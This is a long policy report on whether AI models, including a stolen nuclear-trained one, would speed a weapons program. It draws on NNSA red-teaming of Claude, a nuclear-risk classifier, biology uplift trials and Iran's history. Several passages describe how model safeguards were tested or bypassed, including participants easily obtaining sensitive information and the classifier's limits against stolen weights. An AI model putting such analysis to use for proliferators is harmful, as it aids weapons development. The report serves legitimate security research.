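A model's knowledge is of little use to a weapons program unless the program's staff can apply it in their work. The US government has tested public AI models on nuclear weapons questions since 2024, but it keeps the results secret. Biologists have published much more, including a trial in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models to advise them. These biology studies are therefore the best public evidence of how much AI advice helps with practical work, though they are only a rough guide to weapons work.

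### The government's secret tests

In April 2024, NNSA began "red teaming" Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways someone could misuse it, such as to develop a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency worked in a top secret environment and later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run through February 2025.

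Unlike Anthropic's staff, NNSA's staff can recognize a real secret in a model's answer. The results are hard to publish because confirming that an answer was right would reveal the secret. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Both sides evidently thought the risk worth watching, since the tests continued, but they would also have kept testing if they had found nothing alarming and expected later models to be more capable.

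The work did lead to a public tool, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with people who lack clearances, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that they tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts to avoid using real conversations.

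Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are mostly innocent, so false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. The classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified those conversations as harmless.

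The 96 percent figure measures how well the classifier detects a kind of conversation. It would be the same whether Claude's answers were useless or extremely helpful to a weapons program, so it doesn't measure uplift. The classifier also runs separately from the model's weights, so it would not protect a stolen model.

Some critics doubt that the exercise protects anything. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025) reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theater. Khlaaf argues that a model cannot reveal secrets it never saw, which would make the classifier unnecessary. That objection wouldn't apply to a nuclear-trained model, but Khlaaf is right that building a classifier does not show that Claude knows anything dangerous.

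### Why outsiders struggle to test nuclear risk

Developers publish much more about biology than about nuclear weapons. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes about 16 pages on biological capabilities in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the document released with the model to describe its abilities and risks. Those pages include a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. In a 2025 trial with novices, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 provided notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which was one reason it gave the model a stricter safety rating. No comparable trial for nuclear weapons is publicly known.

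The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains part of the difference. In 2025 the forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts, who pointed out that much of the information needed for a realistic test is classified or sensitive. Without that information, a company has trouble designing the test and deciding what score should count as dangerous.

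They also found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, and they considered access to nuclear material a bigger obstacle for a malicious actor than knowledge. The forum concluded that it may be better to focus on securing nuclear facilities and materials than on what AI models can do. AI companies have an interest in this conclusion because it shifts much of the work to nuclear plant operators, but the nuclear experts agreed with it.

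It fits a terrorist group better than a state, and the workshops covered theft and sabotage, not weaponization. Case Lackner and Kara, who took part in the same project, add that some experts doubted how much the newest models contribute, because older software could already sift large amounts of data.

Other studies have also set the question aside. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on discussions among 32 senior experts about how commercial technology affects nuclear security. The three main risks it lists include proliferation and terrorism, but it excludes the question of how far AI might "uplift" actors with little capability. The public evidence on nuclear uplift is therefore almost entirely expert opinion, and the biology trials give some idea of how reliable such opinion is.

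### Written tests of practical skill

The Virology Capabilities Test covers the practical laboratory knowledge that virus researchers often pick up from colleagues. Many of its questions involve an experiment that has gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Experts answered 21.1 percent of the text-only questions correctly.

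That score is better than it looks, because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if the person marks all the true ones and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75 percent of the time gets all five right only 24 percent of the time (0.75^5). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

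The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lead with its own questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts scored 44 percent on troubleshooting problems in biology, and the best models scored a little over 80 percent.

The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a model (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20 percent had succeeded without a model, for example, about 54 percent would have succeeded with one.

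In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

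The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. People sometimes asked poor questions or failed to get the model's best answer. A weapons program with a stolen model could have the same difficulty, especially if its staff had never worked with such a system. Nearly 90 percent of the participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. At least on tasks like these, the absence of refusals would give a stolen model little advantage over a public one.

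### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of that difference. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

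Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials, but nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to choose. They could try each task as often as they liked. Active Site used versions of the models without the usual safety classifiers, so those classifiers could not have caused a weak result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

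The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) did so.

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect with so few successes. They therefore also looked at the separate tasks and steps. Of the participants with a model, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without one, and the group with a model succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

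Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest harm or a substantial benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says this result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", with signs of a modest one.

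Before the results were known, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both estimates were too high, and the predicted gap between the groups did not appear. Nuclear experts who estimate how much AI would help a weapons program have no trial results to check their estimates against, so their figures deserve at least as much caution.

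Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. During the trial, participants with models came to think the models were less useful, while those without increasingly believed a model would have helped.

A smaller pilot took place at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories behind Chandler. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how employees with no experience of such work tried to make bacteria produce a particular molecule, some with a reasoning model and others with only the internet. Ten people took part, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

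The AI Security Institute reports more positive results for hands-on work. It says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the numbers. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The link between use and success in the institute's studies could also arise if people whose experiments were going well had more reason to keep asking questions.

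### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The weak result in the laboratory may have come from the participants' lack of manual skill, in which case a better stolen model would help only a little. But if the participants failed because the models gave them bad advice, a better model could help a lot.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing pieces and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work.

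Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose plan could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was about 41 percent, roughly twice what the original count implied. The models often gave incorrect advice, and some of those errors no longer occur with models from 2026.

Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and 12 finished the task. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful workers. It still suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem.

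The results of the cell-growing task are also evidence against manual skill being the main barrier. Researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model.

A cybersecurity trial shows that long tasks are difficult even when they need no manual skill. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, participants at several skill levels attempted full attacks on computer systems, with or without AI. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

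| Trial | Task | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Writing a laboratory plan | Odds of a feasible plan 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Doing laboratory tasks | Success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
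| RAND | Completing a cyberattack from start to finish | Mostly no statistically significant gain |

The figures use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. The result for growing cells would be 1.8 if expressed as odds, like the 4.7 in the first row. But the gap between written and practical work is large enough that the different measures are unlikely to explain all of it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. A novice may leave out the correct terms and important details that an expert would include, and may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A written question also covers only one decision, while a laboratory task requires many in a row, and a person can forget, misread or spill something between them.

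### Noticing a fault and explaining it

Most troubleshooting questions describe a fault that someone has already noticed, and the model has to explain it. In a laboratory or factory, somebody first has to see that something looks wrong and realize that it matters.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, estimates that in biology, manual techniques take days to weeks to learn, recognizing common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no document covers takes years of practice. These are estimates, not measurements, though SecureBio's staff have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. SecureBio is also arguing that the barrier to biological weapons is lower than many believe.

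A model that can interpret images makes problems easier to notice. The AI Security Institute found that models first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. A novice who cannot tell whether a sample is contaminated could photograph it and ask. But 40 percent of the AI group in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image, although they could have at any time. A text-only model such as Chandler could not process the photograph.

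Someone who can explain a fault must also decide what to do about it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next step in 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents saw only the records that existed at the time of each decision. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent.

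A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to see which part of it mattered. The test is small, and it treats the laboratories' own decisions as the correct answers, though these may not always have been the best ones. But it uses some of the strongest models of September 2026, so it suggests that newer models still have the weakness seen in the earlier trials.

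Reilly and colleagues' agents were in nearly the position of a public model with a stolen archive. They could read the records and explain what had happened, but they still needed someone to point them to the important detail, which an experienced weapon designer could do and a beginner often couldn't. A nuclear-trained model might do better if it had learned from many past decisions which details tend to matter, but no published test has compared such a model with a public model that has the archive.

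Laboratory evidence also tends to be messier than test questions. Older tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, therefore introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. A weapons archive would also contain many failed experiments and conflicting observations.

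### From a biology laboratory to a weapons program

Even in biology, uplift in a trial does not translate into an equal increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They apparently thought other obstacles would remain. A nuclear weapons program faces more obstacles, including the need for fissile material.

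Slower feedback is the most important difference for judging a model's advice. Participants in Active Site's trial could send off their DNA and get the results within 24 hours. A weapons program may have to wait months to find out whether a new plant works, and it may never carry out a full test. A simple formula shows why the delay matters:

**Expected time for a step = time per attempt / chance of success**

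Suppose each attempt succeeds one time in four. If an attempt takes a day, the step takes four days on average, and advice that makes success 1.4 times as likely saves a little over a day. If an attempt takes six months, the step takes two years on average, and the advice saves about seven months. The formula exaggerates the saving because it assumes that people do not learn from their failures. The 1.4 figure, taken from Active Site, is only illustrative here because it measures success over a whole trial, not at each attempt.

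Likewise, a wrong suggestion that leads to one extra attempt wastes a day in the first case and six months in the second. Active Site's participants received many wrong suggestions and could discover some of them quickly. A weapons program would discover them late, and would need to be surer of an answer before acting on it. A source it can check, such as a test report, would therefore be more valuable to it than to a biology laboratory.

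Mistakes are more serious when materials are scarce. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had unlimited attempts and did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results therefore do not show whether novices could set up a working laboratory themselves. A state with only enough fissile material for one weapon cannot use it for practice, and buying replacement equipment may alert other governments. An accident could also kill staff or reveal the program. These risks would make a program slower to try what a model suggests.

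A state, however, would not leave the work to a lone novice. It would have physicists, engineers and machinists who could divide the tasks and check one another. Hong and colleagues think trained people can make better use of a model because they ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers. But RAND's cyber trial found little clear gain at any skill level.

An expert team also needs less help, so a model could save it less work even if the team finds the model easier to use. A team with moderate expertise may gain the most, because it knows enough to check an answer but not enough to find it without help. Many engineers in a country with a civil nuclear program would fit that description.

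The two fields also differ in how much information is public. A novice in biology can find textbooks, detailed instructions and videos of almost any basic technique, which helped the internet group and made it harder for the models to add anything. Nobody has posted comparable lessons on building nuclear weapons, so good advice on weaponization would probably help more, whether it came from a nuclear-trained model or from documents. YouTube's popularity in the trial suggests that any training films and photographs in the archive could be among the most useful things to steal.

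### Trials that predate current models

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Active Site's participants used models available in the summer of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Zhang and colleagues' novices used models of about the same age. The AI Security Institute's results cover models released up to October 2025. Today's models make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that new trials could find greater uplift. People have also had more practice using them. The older results therefore probably underestimate how much a current public model can help a novice.

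Active Site's trial may instead overstate the practical help a thief would get from a stolen model. Chandler's original base models are older and generally weaker than the models in the trial. Training them on a nuclear archive would add facts, but it would not necessarily make them better at guiding a novice through a long task. This may not hold for subjects that only the archive covers.

Better public models also increase what a thief could do without the stolen model. Allison and Herzog include a scenario in which AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. Models have already outperformed people with doctorates on written biology questions.

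### The comparison nobody has made

These trials all compare people who have a model with people who do not, so they do not show whether a thief choosing between an archive and a model trained on it would get more help from the model.

One task in Zhang and colleagues' study comes close. It gave novices a difficult virology design problem and the published paper it was based on, whether or not they had a model. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reduced the benefit of having a model, since both groups started with the most important source. That would be consistent with the case for stealing documents, but they did not measure the effect.

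A study of teaching suggests that a model can also extract unwritten know-how from records. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared ways of helping OpenAI's GPT-4o respond to students' mistakes. GPT-4o's responses scored higher with guidance that a model had drawn from tutoring conversations than with a framework that researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors. Adding the framework to the guidance lowered the scores slightly.

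The tutors had apparently shown more in their conversations than they could explain in interviews. If the same is true of weapon designers, minutes of design reviews and letters about faulty parts could be more instructive than a designer's textbook. But the model in this study turned the conversations into written guidance for another model to use, without needing to train on them, so a thief with the documents could try the same thing with a public model. However, teaching is very different from weapons work, and tutoring conversations record nearly everything that passes between tutor and student, while an engineering archive is less complete.

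Researchers could directly compare a model trained on documents with the documents themselves, without using any nuclear data. A company whose product is harmless but hard to make could lend its archive. One group of engineers would get the documents and a public model, a second would get only a model trained on the documents, and a third would get only a public model. The researchers could measure how long each group took to make a working product and how many attempts failed. Running the trial with both beginners and experienced engineers would show whether the better choice depends on the thief's experience.

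## Iran: how material, engineering and testing limit what knowledge can do

Engineers in a trial like that could buy whatever parts and materials they needed. A nuclear weapons program usually can't, and sceptics think this limits it far more than gaps in its knowledge do. Iran is a good test of their view. Before 2003 it studied how to build a nuclear weapon but had no fissile material to put in one. By June 2025 it had enough uranium for about ten weapons if enriched further, but it had not built any.

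### The weapons work before 2003

Iran's weapons work began in the late 1980s at its Physics Research Centre, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). In the early 2000s, Iran consolidated the work under the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The IAEA concluded that Iran's coordinated effort lasted until the end of 2003 and that some separate activities continued until 2009. Iran denied ever having such a program.

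Iran's work ranged from computer modeling to studies of how to fit a warhead to a missile. But the IAEA judged that it did not go beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency called the modeling incomplete and fragmented.

Some of the program's problems were gaps in knowledge. One planned process for treating uranium was "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran's own civil nuclear program had available, so other Iranian engineers knew how to do it better. The IAEA does not explain why the weapons team did not use their methods, but secrecy may have kept the two groups apart. A stolen model could have helped here, because the team could have consulted it without telling anyone outside, but a report from the civil program would have helped just as much.

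But better knowledge would not have given Iran a bomb by 2003. Any nuclear material the AMAD Plan had was too little for the IAEA to distinguish from measurement error in Iran's accounts. Inspectors had suspected a mine of supplying the program, but it could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. By the formula in the first section, material was the longer branch by years.

Iran also seems to have left some foreign documents unused. Inspectors found a 15-page paper on making uranium metal and weapon parts, and the IAEA had information that the Khan network may have supplied Iran with a weapon design in the early 1990s. The IAEA found no work that it could trace directly to either. Iran may have hidden such work, but the finding is easier to believe because Libya left its own copy unused.

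Iran's leaders stopped the coordinated program. An opposition group had exposed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and the United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003. US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work mainly because of international pressure.

### A Soviet weapons scientist in Tehran

In its November 2011 report on Iran, the IAEA described "strong indications" that a foreign expert had assisted the work, RFE/RL reported. According to Warrick's *Russian Scientist's Aid to Iran Offers Peek at Nuclear Program*, Western diplomats identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a secret Soviet weapons facility.

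Danilenko gave RFE/RL a different account. He contacted the Iranian embassy in 1995, when he needed work, and lectured in Iran for six years on using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. He said he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets.

Albright, a former inspector, calls it "preposterous" that Danilenko was only helping with diamonds, because the man who hired him ran the Physics Research Centre. He also points to a 2003 Iranian experiment that used a measuring instrument Danilenko had described in a research paper more than ten years earlier. These links are suggestive, but they do not prove what Danilenko taught or what he knew about its purpose.

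If the IAEA and Albright are right, Iran paid the paper's author for years of his time, even though it could have read about the instrument in the open literature. He could explain what the paper left out and answer questions when experiments went wrong. A model trained on his old laboratory's records might have done part of this.

UN officials, diplomats and weapons experts told Warrick that foreign scientists such as Danilenko let Iran quickly solve technical problems that could otherwise have taken years. That may be true of particular components, but Iran had no fissile material when the program stopped in 2003, so any years saved on those components had not brought a weapon closer.

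Hiring Danilenko also left evidence for investigators, who learned about equipment bought for his work. The IAEA got some of its information by interviewing him. Using a stolen model instead would not create a witness like him, which is an advantage for a government trying to keep its program secret.

### The archive in the warehouse

The IAEA wrote in 2015 that it had information that the AMAD staff had fully recorded their work before closing the program. On the night of January 31, 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took what appears to have been much of that record. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on television three months later. He said it weighed half a ton and consisted of 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 CDs. Iran called the material fake, but US officials judged it genuine.

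At 500 words a page, the 55,000 pages would make a text file of about 165 megabytes, roughly a quarter of the text Sandia first added to Chandler. The thieves needed vehicles because Iran had kept so many of the records on paper.

Most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so it had little to learn from Iran about building them. Israel used the archive as evidence. Netanyahu could show dated letters, photographs and drawings, which other governments could examine. A model trained on the same archive would have been nearly useless as evidence, because nobody could have shown that its answers came from Iranian records.

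The archive also shows that a complete set of documents may achieve little by itself. Iran kept the records for 14 years after the program ended and still had many of the people who had written them, but it did not build a weapon, probably by choice. The records would still have shortened a restart, which is why a state that wants to keep the option of building a weapon would store them.

Israel has also targeted scientists whose knowledge was not on paper. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush in November 2020, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists during its June 2025 campaign. Their successors would not need a stolen model to search whatever copies of the records survive, because they could use a public one. An American nuclear-trained model could add the experience of a laboratory whose weapons worked, which Iran's archive lacks.

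### Enriched uranium and two military campaigns

Enriching uranium took Iran much longer than the AMAD studies. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings and parts from the Khan network in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium only in April 2006. Sanctions made equipment hard to buy, and Iranian engineers needed years to make the centrifuges work reliably. For most of that period, engineering determined when Iran would have material.

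After 2006, political choice mattered more. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

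Israel attacked that day, and the United States joined on June 22. Murphy (2026) writes in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

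Stolen weapon designs would probably have been worth more to Iran just before those strikes than at any earlier time. Iran had nearly all the material it needed, so weaponization had become the part that would take longer. The strikes made obtaining the material take longer again, though nobody outside Iran knows by how much.

Most of the uranium seems to have survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance there in satellite images.

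On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war was still going on in October, when Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. By then the IAEA had gone more than a year without access to any of the bombed sites. Since June 2025 it has inspected only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, most recently on September 12–15, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

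The most important unknown is a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported on November 13 that the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19. Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks.

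Stolen weapon knowledge could save Iran a lot of time if that plant or another hidden one works, because Iran could then finish enriching its uranium quickly. Without a working plant, the knowledge might save no time until Iran builds one.

The table gives the most likely obstacle in each period. The dates overlap in reality, and the last column is a judgment based on incomplete evidence.

| Period | What Iran had | What most likely held it back |
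|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s to 2003 | Weapon studies, some foreign help, very little nuclear material | Material, because its centrifuge engineering was slow |
| 2004 to 2009 | The AMAD records, scattered studies, a young enrichment program | The decision to stop, and still material |
| 2010 to 2020 | A large enrichment industry, under agreed limits from 2016 | Political choice |
| 2021 to June 2025 | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Political choice, with weaponization the longest remaining task |
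| Since June 2025 | Uranium it may have trouble reaching, and damaged plants | Access to material, and rebuilding under threat of attack |

Missing knowledge slowed individual tasks, but in no period does it seem to have been the main obstacle to a first weapon.

### Why sceptics put material first

The sceptics' case applies beyond Iran. Fissile material comes from large, expensive plants that take years to build and run, and knowing how a weapon works does not shorten their construction. A weapons program must then make precise parts, test them, and replace the ones that fail. Other governments may discover the program at any stage and cut off its supplies or bomb its sites, which can delay it by more time than a stolen secret saved.

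The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing material for the bombs than on designing and building them. Of the roughly $1.9 billion it had spent by the end of 1945, about $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Together, these two sites cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs for about $74 million, or 4 percent of the total. The plants in the Nth Country Experiment's cost estimate would likewise have cost far more than the experiment's three person-years of design work.

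However, the cost of design work doesn't show how much it affected the schedule. Los Alamos cost little, but its plutonium bomb was ready to test only at about the time Hanford had made enough plutonium for it. A year's delay in the design would have delayed the first plutonium bomb by nearly a year. Some of the money spent at Oak Ridge went to building plants for several enrichment methods at once, because nobody knew which would succeed. A later program with good records could avoid some of that expense.

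Iran illustrates the discovery part of the argument best. Allison and Herzog count four clear cases since 1991 in which other countries uncovered a secret nuclear effort: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. In Iraq, Iran and Syria, the discovery involved equipment or plants for producing material. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007. The count is limited because it leaves out any program that nobody has found.

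Even small purchases can attract attention. The IAEA learned that Iran had asked about buying a high-speed camera. Iran confirmed the enquiry but said the camera was for conventional purposes and that it never bought one. A program might learn from a stolen archive or model which equipment it needs, but it would still have to order or build that equipment.

A full nuclear test is even harder to hide. According to Allison and Herzog, the organization that monitors the nuclear test ban aims to detect explosions equal to 1,000 tons of TNT at least 90 percent of the time. Allison and Herzog expect simulation to replace more of this testing, though the dispute over the Los Alamos codes suggests a limit to how much it can replace.

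### Work that inspectors cannot see

The best reply to the sceptics is that once a state has material, the expensive plants needed to make it no longer delay the weapon. The state can do the remaining work in places that are hard to find, and each month it saves on weaponization brings the weapon almost a month closer.

The remaining work is hard to check, as inspectors found at Parchin, an Iranian military site. The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 for tests with explosives. When the agency's director general first entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Iran had by then carried out extensive work at the site, which the IAEA said "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. Iran said the building had always held chemicals for making explosives, but samples and satellite pictures did not support this.

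Spies can discover weapon work, as the theft of the archive showed, because it requires people who might talk and records that someone might steal. A model that replaced some of the experts would reduce the risk of someone talking, but it would also give spies new targets: the computers running it and the logs of users' questions.

AI might also help states produce fissile material, which would undermine the strongest part of the sceptics' argument. Allison and Herzog suggest that language models could guide decisions about enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing. Combined with 3D printing, this guidance could let a state make parts it now has to import under export controls. These are mostly possibilities for now, and no public case shows a state producing fissile material sooner because of a language model.

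Even so, Iran's history gives the idea some support. The centrifuge drawings and parts Iran bought from the Khan network may have helped it more than anything it learned about weapon design, although the engineering still took 19 years.

### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog put the contest between secret programs and inspectors into a formal model, which they published in September 2025. It has two indexes. One is a proliferator's ability to evade detection, which starts at 20. The other is the world's ability to detect secret work, which starts at 50. The difference between them drives the rest of the model:

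**Gap = evasion − detection = 20 − 50 = −30**

A negative gap means that the inspectors are ahead. Allison and Herzog chose these values to reflect a consensus that detection currently has a meaningful advantage. The values are not measurements, and the indexes have no units that anyone could check against a real program.

The model turns the gap into a probability that the world will detect a secret attempt:

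**Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))**

Detection is almost certain at the starting gap of −30 and still 98 percent likely at −10, but the chance falls to 55 percent at zero and 12 percent at +10. Nearly all the change happens between −10 and +10, so the result depends mainly on when evasion overtakes detection.

Evasion grows smoothly as commercial technology improves, at one of three assumed rates. Detection rises in two steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 points after seven, because governments tend to improve it after crises. Allison and Herzog also assume that states make an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, which would be the case if, for example, ten capable states each had a 0.5 percent chance of starting one in any year.

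| Scenario | Years until evasion overtakes detection | Expected undetected attempts in 10 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |

A short calculation nearly reproduces these results. In the first scenario, the lines cross with 3.7 years of the decade left, and after that about 90 percent of attempts go undetected. At 0.05 attempts a year, that gives 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.17. The model's forecast therefore follows almost entirely from two assumptions, the crossing date and the number of attempts.

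Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable if the initial gap changes by up to 20 percent, but a larger change has a clear effect. If evasion started at 30 instead of 20 in the slowest scenario, it would overtake detection after about four years, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt would rise from 16 percent to nearly 25 percent.

They also modeled states becoming bolder as their advantage grows. In the fastest scenario, this raised the chance of an undetected attempt from 33 to 76 percent. Large, early investments in detection nearly eliminated the risk in the slowest scenario but reduced it only to 59 percent in the fastest one with bolder states. They conclude that if AI advances that quickly, controls on model weights and efforts to reduce states' desire for weapons would help more than better detectors.

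Even this model includes the bottleneck that sceptics describe. It caps evasion at 120 to represent the physical constraints on producing material, and Allison and Herzog apply that cap even to "superintelligent design aids". They call the number a stylized proxy, so it reflects their view that such constraints exist but is not an estimate of how tight they are.

The model cannot show whether stolen weights are worth more than stolen documents, because either theft would add an unknown number of points to evasion. It is most useful for treating secrecy as something a program can gain separately from speed.

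### Whether a program could absorb the technology

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that AI would help states' weapons programs much. As Allison and Herzog summarize his argument, states may struggle to adopt new technologies and fit them into existing work. Earlier technologies disappointed because they were complex, required tacit knowledge and ended up in weak institutions.

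Allison and Herzog answer that those earlier technologies were mostly hardware, while general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so a state is likely to have people who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

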